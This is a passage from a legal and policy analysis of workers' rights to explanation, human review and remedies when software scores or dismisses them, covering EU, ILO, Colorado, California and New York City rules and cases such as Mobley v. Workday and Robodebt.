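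A complex formula does not meet that standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step in the calculation, because an ordinary person could not understand either. A company also cannot refuse to explain its system because it is too complicated. For profiling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

For the woman in the warehouse, the explanation might be "Had you scanned eight more items an hour, your score would have stayed above 60." It is short and she could check it, but it covers only data the program used, so she would have to raise the weight of the goods herself. The applicant whose CV scored 41 could be told the score he would have received without his three-year career gap.

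The Austrian judge had wanted CK to get more detail. An expert he appointed thought she should receive the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor and a list of other scores from the months around hers, so that she could test whether the explanation was true. The judge feared that without such detail a company could give false information. The Court replied that she can demand the credit profile itself, and that the agency must explain any difference between the real result and the one it reported to her. This helps people who notice a discrepancy, as CK did. Someone who receives a plausible but false explanation would need a regulator or a judge to examine the system.

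The larger limit is that the judgment covers only decisions made by software alone. If a manager genuinely reviewed the dismissal, this article does not require the warehouse to explain the program's logic. The woman can still ask for a copy of her personal data, including her pick counts and weekly scores, because that right applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The employer has a month to reply and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. In Germany a worker has only three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court, so she may have to sue before the data arrives.

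### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that rule because the competing interests must be weighed in each case, so a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person receives.

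An employer therefore cannot refuse disclosure just by citing a confidentiality clause in its contract with the supplier. The supplier still has some protection, since a judge may see the weights and release only a summary. The procedure's weakness is that it starts only when the worker complains or sues. CK won a final ruling in 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still deciding what it entitled her to. Few people who have just lost a job can wait that long, and the amount at stake in a single rejected application or suspended shift rarely justifies a claim.

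### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply even when a manager makes the final decision, because it covers decisions that an employer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal effects on the worker or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand that the employer give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

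To meet this requirement, an employer would have to disclose that a program had scored the worker and recommended dismissal, and what else the manager considered, if anything. Writing that "a manager reviewed your performance" would not be enough. If the manager considered nothing else, an honest explanation is evidence against the employer.

The article sets no deadline and gives no right to a review or correction. It does not cover software outside the Act's definition of AI. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive. Like the Act's other duties for employment systems, it will probably not apply until December 2027. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* notes that the Act does not entitle every worker to an explanation followed by a challenge and a review.

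### Review and rectification on platforms

Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive lets a courier ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must give the explanation without undue delay, orally or in writing. The platform must also name a human contact, not a chatbot, with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons with the courier.

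If the platform restricts, suspends or closes the courier's account, refuses to pay for work or changes his contractual status, it must send him written reasons, without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. He, or a representative acting for him, can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated written reply.

If the decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it. If correction is no longer possible, the platform must offer adequate compensation. For example, a worker blocked over a busy weekend should receive money for the work he lost.

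Because the two deadlines fit together badly, a courier who asks for a review ten days after a suspension may get an answer after the period for rectification has ended. A court is unlikely to let a platform benefit from its own slow reply, but the courier is safer asking at once. Article 11 also excludes people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation on online platforms, broadly the self-employed who sell to consumers through such platforms. That regulation has its own rules on reasons and complaints. Most couriers cannot rely on Article 10 or Article 11 until their countries adopt the necessary laws.

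### ILO Convention 193

Government, employer and worker delegates to the International Labour Conference adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work.

ILO Convention No. 193 covers people who work for pay through a digital labour platform, "regardless of their classification of status in employment". A self-employed driver therefore has the same basic protection as an employed one, and the convention covers people who label images at home as well as couriers. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, concludes from the drafting record that it does not cover plain job boards.

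Its rules on automated systems are in Articles 13 to 16. Platforms must tell workers (before engaging them) and their representatives which systems monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions about it, and how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work (Article 13). States must ensure "responsible use" of the systems, consistent with fundamental rights such as collective bargaining and freedom from discrimination (Article 14). Workers can ask to see, correct and erase their personal data (Article 16).

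Under Article 15, a worker must have access, on request and without unreasonable delay, to a written explanation of significant decisions that harm her working arrangements and access to work. She must also have access to a review, "as appropriate", of decisions that withhold money due to her, suspend or deactivate her account, or end her engagement. States must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review. Article 17 requires states to prohibit suspensions, deactivations and terminations on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, and Article 21 requires easy access to fair dispute resolution and remedies.

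The protection Article 15 gives workers depends on how the word "appropriate" is interpreted. De Stefano argues that a review requires a person who assesses the decision, considers the worker's account and can reverse the outcome, since running the same data through the same program again would not be a review. That reading is the more sensible one, but the text does not state it explicitly. The employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated the article behind closed doors, so the record gives judges little help in interpreting it. De Stefano assisted the workers' side and had drafted a model convention for the international trade unions, and platforms will no doubt argue for a weaker requirement.

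Article 15 applies to decisions "generated by" an automated system, whereas the EU directive also covers decisions that a system only supported. A platform could therefore claim that Article 15 does not apply if an employee clicks on each suspension, because a person generated the decision. Article 24 requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, but De Stefano argues that this cannot justify withholding what workers need to use their rights.

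Even if two states ratified the Convention before the end of 2026, it would bind them only from late 2027, and it would bind other states only once they had ratified it. According to Bot Populi, the United States and New Zealand voted against it and fourteen governments abstained, including Australia, Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. These countries include several of the largest markets for platform work, though some may ratify later. Countries that ratify can still go further than the Convention requires, because ILO conventions set a minimum.

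The platform rules do not directly cover the woman in the warehouse, because no platform engaged her. The Wolters Kluwer article argues that their sequence of explanation and review should serve as a benchmark for ordinary workplaces, which can also have powerful systems that workers cannot see into. Courts in some countries already consult ILO conventions that do not bind them. The article acknowledges that ordinary workplaces may need different rules, for instance where employees already have a right of appeal. A warehouse worker who can turn to a works council and a dismissal court has protections that a courier may lack when an app cuts them off overnight.

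### Colorado and California

Colorado's SB 26-189 gives ordinary employees the fullest set of rights. As enacted, it applies these rights when a system materially influences a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces someone's job or pay. Within 30 days, the employer must send the worker a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, and an explanation of her rights. She can then ask how to obtain her personal data and correct anything factually wrong or materially inaccurate. She can also ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", to the extent commercially reasonable.

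The statute requires the person conducting that review to have authority to change the decision and training for the task. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, must not default to the system's output, and must know enough about its inputs, limitations and principal factors to understand it. The statute sets no minimum time for a case and does not protect the reviewer if her manager dislikes the result.

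The state's attorney general had to fill in the details. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required notices to state the principal reasons for a decision. An employer could not have just cited its internal standards, and if a score was among the reasons, it would have had to disclose the score and the data behind it. An applicant rejected because software had inferred her social class from her job history and address would have learned of that inference. But the draft accepted some vague reasons as specific, such as "health condition information", which would not have told an applicant which condition had counted against her.

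After more than sixty comments, the department revised the draft in October, including its provisions on disclosure and human review, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). It adopted rules on 19 November. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that, under these rules, whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on the potential harm to the person, the cost, the technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review has to support its refusal with specific evidence, which should be difficult for a dismissal, where the harm is large and the review may take one phone call.

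The act covers only work that creates or may create an employment relationship, so genuine contractors have no claim. The department also interprets the act as not applying to state and local governments.

Luitel (2026), in *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules*, defends the act for keeping the rights "a regular person can actually use". These rights are easier to understand than the impact assessments that the 2024 law required. But people can use them only after the harm, and only individually. An applicant who asks for a review of her own rejection cannot see that the same tool rejected most applicants over 50.

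California gives a dismissed employee less. If her employer relied primarily on an automated system, SB 947 entitles her to a notice and, on request, a description of her own data that the system primarily used. An earlier version would have given her a copy of the most recent 12 months of that data, according to the amended digest reproduced by GovBuddy. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (California State Senate, 2026), an article on the sponsor's website, overstates the final text by reporting that workers could ask to review the data set behind the decision. A description such as "items scanned per hour, 1 to 21 March" would not let her check any of the figures. The law gives her no review after the dismissal, because it requires someone to corroborate the system's output before the employer acts on it.

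| Right | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decision by software alone | Explanation of how the system used her data; usually a chance to contest the result | One month for the explanation, extendable by two | A person acting for the employer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a listed high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | Nobody |
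| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decision that a system took or supported | Explanation; written reasons for serious decisions; rectification or compensation | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect; reply to a review request in two weeks | The platform, which chooses the person |
| ILO Convention 193, Article 15 | Decision that a system generated | Written explanation; review of the most serious decisions | No unreasonable delay | The platform, with "appropriate human involvement" |
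| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | Notice; correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable | 30 days for the notice | A trained person with authority to override |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal that relied primarily on a system | Notice; description of her data on request | Notice comes with the decision | Nobody after the decision |

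### The warehouse dismissal in Colorado

Suppose the warehouse is in Denver and dismisses the woman on 1 March 2027. The company has until 31 March to send her a notice. In it, the company explains that a program scored her work, that her score stayed below 60 for three weeks, and that a manager approved the program's recommendation. She asks for her data and sees that her pick counts fell on the Monday she moved to the heavy aisle.

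Her request for correction fails because the act does not require employers to correct scores, and the pick counts are accurate. She could argue that omitting the move makes the record materially inaccurate, but the company can answer that the record is only incomplete. In the EU she would have a better argument, because Article 16 of the GDPR lets people complete incomplete data, including by adding their own statement.

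The human review suits her case much better. She sends the rota and her team leader's name with her request, so the reviewer will find it hard to overlook the relevant evidence. The August draft gave employers 45 days to complete a review, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026). If she applied on the day the notice arrived, she could therefore wait until 15 May, almost eleven weeks after her dismissal.

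If the reviewer agrees with the worker, the company has to reconsider the decision, but the act does not require it to pay her for the weeks in between. Under the EU directive, a platform worker could demand compensation for those weeks. If the company ignores a worker's request under the act, she cannot sue under it, and a federal court order currently restricts the attorney general from enforcing it.

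### Where the claims fail

Workers can't use any of these rights if they don't know that software was involved. The explanations under the GDPR, Article 86 and the Convention come only on request. CK knew what to ask because the phone operator had cited her credit assessment when it refused her. A dismissal letter signed by a manager contains no such clue, and a rejected applicant often receives no letter.

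Colorado, California and the EU directive require employers to give workers some information without being asked, but the employer first decides whether its own system triggered the duty. A company that believes the score was a minor factor in a decision will send nothing, and the worker then has no reason to question that belief. In the EU, any worker can partly get around this by asking for a copy of her personal data. She doesn't have to mention algorithms, and a column of weekly scores in the reply would show her that a program had been rating her.

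The reviewer may be the same manager who made the decision. The GDPR requires only that the reviewer be a person acting for the organisation, and the directive does not say which of the platform's staff must handle a review. Colorado's statute lets the employer designate the reviewer. The attorney general's August draft would have improved on this by asking employers, where feasible, not to choose the original decision-maker or someone who reports to that person, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026). This would often not be feasible in a firm with only one manager.

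Going back to the manager who made the decision can make sense when the mistake is clerical, because she knows the file and can correct a wrong date in minutes. But a manager who approved a dismissal in 20 seconds would have to admit that she never looked at the case, and she can easily avoid that by pointing to the score, which is still below 60. A reviewer from another site would have less to defend, but she would reach the same result if she looked only at the score and the pick counts, so she needs to hear from the worker. Article 22 of the GDPR, where it applies, usually lets people give their side. Colorado's act requires the reviewer to consider evidence but does not expressly require her to speak to the worker.

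## Who is answerable when an automated decision is wrong?

Suppose the second reviewer also relies on the score and upholds the dismissal of the woman from the heavy aisle. She now needs to know who has to correct the mistake. People use "responsible" to mean three different things. Someone who is answerable owes her an explanation of the decision. Someone who is legally liable owes her a remedy, such as lost wages or her old job. Someone who is to blame acted badly and deserves criticism. The manager who clicked "approve" might have to explain that approval, while the company pays and the director who allowed 20 seconds per case deserves the blame. A company can also be liable without being answerable, for instance if it settles her claim without explaining the decision.

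### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. Makers and operators of ordinary machines meet this condition, because the maker can predict what the machine will do and the operator can follow the manual.
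3. A machine that learns changes its behaviour with experience, so neither of them can predict, even in principle, what it will do.
4. Neither therefore controls its behaviour, and neither is responsible for the harm it causes.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The third step of the argument does not apply to the warehouse program. The program divides, compares the result with 60 and does not learn, so anyone who read the formula could have predicted that it would penalise people who lift heavy goods. The argument fits the hiring tool built on a language model better, since nobody at the software firm could have predicted that a man with a three-year career gap would score 41. But the firm could predict that the tool would mark some people down for irrelevant reasons,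 and it could run tests to estimate how often.

The main reply to Matthias is that an employer can control whether it uses the tool, for which decisions and with what checks, without foreseeing each score. The law has long attached liability to choices of this kind. A delivery company cannot predict which of its drivers will hit a cyclist, yet courts make it pay, because it put the drivers on the road for its own profit and can insure against the risk. The same reasoning applies to a company that uses software to decide its shortlist.

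The reply is convincing about liability but less so about blame. An employer that tested its tool carefully and still rejected a good applicant may owe her compensation without having done anything shameful. In 2016 another philosopher, John Danaher, called the remaining problem a "retribution gap". People who have suffered harm want to find someone who deserves punishment, and they may settle on a scapegoat if nobody does.

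### The moral crumple zone

When an automated decision is wrong, the person working most closely with the system is the most likely to be unfairly blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator, who had little control over what happened, protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

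One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion centred on their errors, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at cruising altitude.

An employee who monitors an automated system can be prosecuted after it causes harm, even when the employer is not. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat to monitor the system, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been streaming a television show, but federal accident investigators also faulted Uber for failing to supervise its operators and for doing too little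 about the complacency that comes with watching a machine that usually works.

A human-in-control rule can shift the blame for a wrongful dismissal from a company to a warehouse manager. Before the rule, a program dismissed people and the company plainly had to answer for it. Afterwards, a manager's name is on every letter, and the company can tell a judge that she decided. If she has ten minutes to review forty names, she is certain to make some mistakes, and the company knows it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. If automation bias accounts for a similar share of managers' errors, an employer can hardly treat each one as a personal failing.

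A rule worded "The reviewing manager is responsible for the accuracy of each dismissal" creates a crumple zone, because it gives the manager a duty without the means to fulfil it. A safer version would read: "The employer may not dismiss anyone on the basis of a score unless a person with the necessary time, information and authority has checked it. The employer answers for the dismissal whether or not that person finds the mistake." The Platform Work Directive partly follows this approach, placing the duty on the platform and protecting overseers from punishment for doing their job. Most other laws put the duty on the employer but don't protect the reviewer in this way.

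A rule that protects managers only when they override a recommendation leaves them exposed when they approve one that later proves wrong. The rule should also cover approvals, but complete immunity would go too far, because a manager who ignored a note from the team leader should have to explain herself. A workable rule would let the employer discipline her for refusing to look at evidence she had, but not for missing evidence it never gave her.

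### How Robodebt lost its owners

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, most of the problem lay higher up the hierarchy. From 2015 to 2019 the government used software to look for overpaid welfare benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. Officials had previously checked discrepancies with employers, but now recipients had to disprove them, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

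The method was a single division, so nobody could blame an opaque machine-learning system, but responsibility was still lost among the people involved. One department oversaw the policy and the law, and another ran the payments. In 2014, lawyers in the first department advised that averaging income in this way would need new legislation, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention this. Those running the scheme could then assume that the other department had settled its legality, ministers could point to their officials, and caseworkers could point to the system and their targets. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

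In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It had claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 430,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison denies this. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials, two of them former heads of department, had broken the public service code of conduct.

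The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said people affected should have a clear route to review and a plain-language explanation of the process, and agencies should publish the rules and algorithms so independent experts can examine them. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. These proposals deal mainly with who is answerable. The closest equivalent for a private employer would be to name one senior person who must be able to explain the system and confirm its legal basis, so that the supplier, the personnel office and the warehouse cannot each assume another has checked.

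### Employers and the tools they buy

An employer that buys an automated tool keeps its duties to its workers. In most European countries, a worker's claim for unfair dismissal is against the company that employed her, whoever wrote the software. American discrimination law follows a similar principle. The Supreme Court noted in 1978 that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory programme to someone else.

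Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Britain, lost access to the app in 2021 after repeated mismatches in its facial recognition checks, which used Microsoft technology. He sued Uber Eats for discrimination without first having to find out which company's software had failed. Uber Eats settled in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the checks discriminated.

Several American states have ruled out software as an excuse for breaking the law. Under Connecticut's SB 5, from 1 October 2026, an employer's use of an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination complaint, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. A court may still consider whether the employer tested for bias. The law firm Shipman & Goodwin says this includes how good and how recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that found bias and kept using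 the tool would therefore gain little from having tested. Colorado's new law also says that using such technology does not excuse a breach of other laws.

California's AB 316 is broader because it isn't limited to discrimination. Since 1 January 2026, businesses that developed, modified or used AI cannot defend themselves by asserting that it caused the harm autonomously (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, 2025). The statute rejects Matthias's conclusion as a defence in court, but it creates no new claim, so a worker must still show that the employer broke another law. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. If its program counted as AI, the warehouse company could no longer defend itself by saying the program acted on its own, but it could still blame its manager or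 the supplier.

### Mobley v. Workday

The supplier is harder to hold responsible, because it has no contract with the worker. In the leading attempt, Derek Mobley sued Workday in the United States in 2023, but did not sue the employers. Many large employers use Workday's software to receive and sort job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, experience in IT support, and anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, that every application failed, and that one he sent at 12:55 a.m. was rejected less than an hour later. Another was for work he was already doing at the same company as a contractor.

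Workday argued in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) that it sells software and that discrimination statutes apply to employers. Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one, and she reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, even if software performs that function. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the jobs himself, and the claim that it had discriminated intentionally. The remaining claims rested mainly on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to.

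Lin's best argument was a hypothetical she put to Workday's lawyer. A supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier could not be liable either, nobody would be. This responsibility gap comes from the law's categories, not from any difficulty in understanding the software, and treating the supplier as the employer's agent closes it.

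The theory does not cover every supplier. Lin noted that a spreadsheet company is not an agent of an employer that uses its product to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Whether the theory covers the supplier of the warehouse program may depend on who set the 60-point threshold. If the company chose it, the program only applied the company's rule. If the supplier set it and the company never reviewed it, the supplier arguably helped decide who lost her job. Even then, the theory covers only discrimination, so it would give the woman no claim against the supplier for a dismissal that was merely mistaken.

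On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday argued that it makes no recommendations, but in its answers it described a feature that rates applicants' skills as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that taking part in the decision was enough, even if the software could not reject anyone by itself. The order's only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify potential members. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

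In June 2026, Lin held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability to proceed (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In September the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone affected by race, sex, age or disability discrimination. According to lawyers at Duane Morris in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide for the whole group at once whether that logic was discriminatory.

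Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Each customer turns on and configures the features, and most never used the skills rating, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

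That last point is serious because it suggests that a long run of rejections doesn't by itself show that the software caused them. The plaintiffs need statistics comparing older and younger applicants, and Bot Mutiny reports Workday's argument that their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. A supplier that doesn't record age can truthfully say that its tool ignores age, and the lack of data makes any effect on older people harder to prove.

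Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few people would do that over a job application. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. The federal employment regulator supported Mobley early in the case. But as Bloomberg Government noted in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, a presidential order of April 2025 directed agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. Private applicants now have to argue that theory without the agencies' support.

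Outside court, Workday appeals to the principle of human control. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that customers "maintain full control" of hiring and that the tools have human oversight "at their core". If that is accurate, it is a good answer to the agency theory. But a supplier can also use this argument to pass liability to its customers, who may in turn blame a recruiter.

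### Product liability in the EU

EU member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. Bauer notes that courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers would help workers, who rarely have access to the system.

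But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Its preamble excludes claims based only on economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. A picker who injured her back because a program set a dangerous pace might have a claim against the supplier, but the woman who lost her job because of the program has none under this directive, and neither does an applicant whom a tool rejected because of his age. The new rules also apply only to products that come onto the market after the deadline, so they don't cover a program that a warehouse bought in 2025.

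The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of these claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a case the directive would make easier. Workers would still have had to show fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing no prospect of agreement, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned.

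Workers can still sue under the discrimination laws, which shift the burden of proof to the employer once the facts suggest discrimination. They can also sue under Article 82 of the GDPR for financial and non-financial harm from unlawful processing of personal data. If the employer and the supplier were both involved in the processing and both responsible for the harm, either may have to pay the full sum, even if the worker sues only that one. Whichever pays can then recover a share from the other.

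### Dividing liability in the warehouse

The best argument for making the supplier pay is that it can prevent the mistake most cheaply. It sells the same program to many warehouses, sees complaints from all of them and would need to add a field for weight only once. If only its customers pay, it has less reason to add one. But the supplier didn't know about the woman's move, and it may not have the money to meet a large claim. Bauer points to the exclusion of generative AI from insurance cover in January 2026, which could leave a small supplier with only its own capital.

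The employer should be answerable to the worker because it chose the program, profits from it, and decides how long a manager has for each case and what she sees. It also knows where people work, and the worker can identify it without knowing anything about the software. The main objection is that a small employer may have been unable to find a defect that the supplier concealed. That is a reason to let the employer recover what it pays the worker from the supplier, but not a good reason to make the worker wait while the two companies argue.

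It makes sense to ask the reviewer for her reasons, because she is the last person who can stop the dismissal, and experiments suggest that people rely less on software when they must answer to others for their decisions. She can easily give them if she did the work. The same argument could be made for personal liability, but that would add little, since she could seldom pay, and it might push her to reject every recommendation or leave the job. In the United States, federal appeals judges in California held in 1993 that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the main discrimination statutes. They assumed that an employer that has to pay will quickly correct its supervisors.

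Colorado's act divides liability for discrimination between supplier and employer according to their relative fault. This is fair to the two companies but can be hard on the worker, because each company is liable for the whole award only if existing law already makes it so. If a court awarded $20,000 and put 30% of the fault on a supplier that had gone bankrupt, the worker could lose $6,000.

It would be better for the employer to pay the worker in full and settle with the supplier afterwards. The reviewer would owe an explanation but no money.

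| What went wrong | Who pays the worker | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The manager had 20 seconds and saw only the score | Employer | Employer |
| The supplier knew that heavy goods lowered scores and left this out of its instructions | Employer | Mostly the supplier |
| The team leader reported the move and the manager approved the dismissal anyway | Employer | Employer, which may discipline the manager |
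| A hiring tool marked down older applicants at 200 companies | Supplier or employer, whichever the applicant sues | Both, according to fault |

The hiring tool needs a different rule because each employer sees only its own applicants, perhaps too few to notice a pattern, while the supplier can look across all 200 companies. Without that rule, an applicant rejected by thirty of them would need thirty lawsuits, each against an employer that could truthfully say it had noticed nothing unusual.

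## What makes these duties enforceable?

If the same hiring tool rejects an applicant at thirty companies, he can prove little until someone measures how the tool treats people like him. In 2021 New York City passed a law meant to make employers post such measurements on their websites. Few have posted any, and the law's design makes it almost impossible to tell how many of the others are breaking it.

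### A law that few employers visibly obey

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools" that employers use for hiring or promotion. Each year an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) postponed enforcement twice before beginning it in July 2023. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

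The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If a tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. Publishing it would, however, give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer under discrimination law. *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large study of the law, puts the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring it at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad result may therefore find it cheaper to publish nothing.

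The bigger loophole is the definition of a covered tool. Under DCWP's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. A company using the tool that scored a man 41 because of his career gap must publish an audit if it gives the score 60% of the weight, but has no duty to him under this law if it weighs the score and the recruiter's opinion equally. Each company decides for itself whether its use of the tool meets the definition, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

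Candidates gain little even when an employer complies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process. According to *Null Compliance*, the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance to accommodate a disability. Most candidates who object to the tool can only decline to apply.

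For the 2024 study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the documents of 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The study does not conclude that the 95% of employers without a report broke the law, because such an employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result or unaware of the law. The students could not tell these cases apart, and the study calls this lack of public knowledge "null compliance".

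Gerchick et al. (2025) later found more reports, but the uncertainty remained. They collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The published results are also hard to interpret. Nearly all the ratios in the 2024 study were above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair or that employers with worse figures withheld them.

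### The audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". Auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it gives no estimate of violations among other employers.

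DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Such evidence is unlikely to appear under a law like this one, because an employer that publishes nothing leaves no sign that it broke the law. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches.

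*Null Compliance* reports that the law gives DCWP no proactive investigatory powers, while Timko and Schmidt report the auditors' finding that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely uses it. The auditors are at least right that DCWP can read public websites without waiting for a complaint. But it needs a way to make employers that disclose nothing say whether they use a tool.

The city has taken steps to strengthen the agency since the audit. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases. In October DCWP proposed a rule to prevent companies from escaping the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming their technology.

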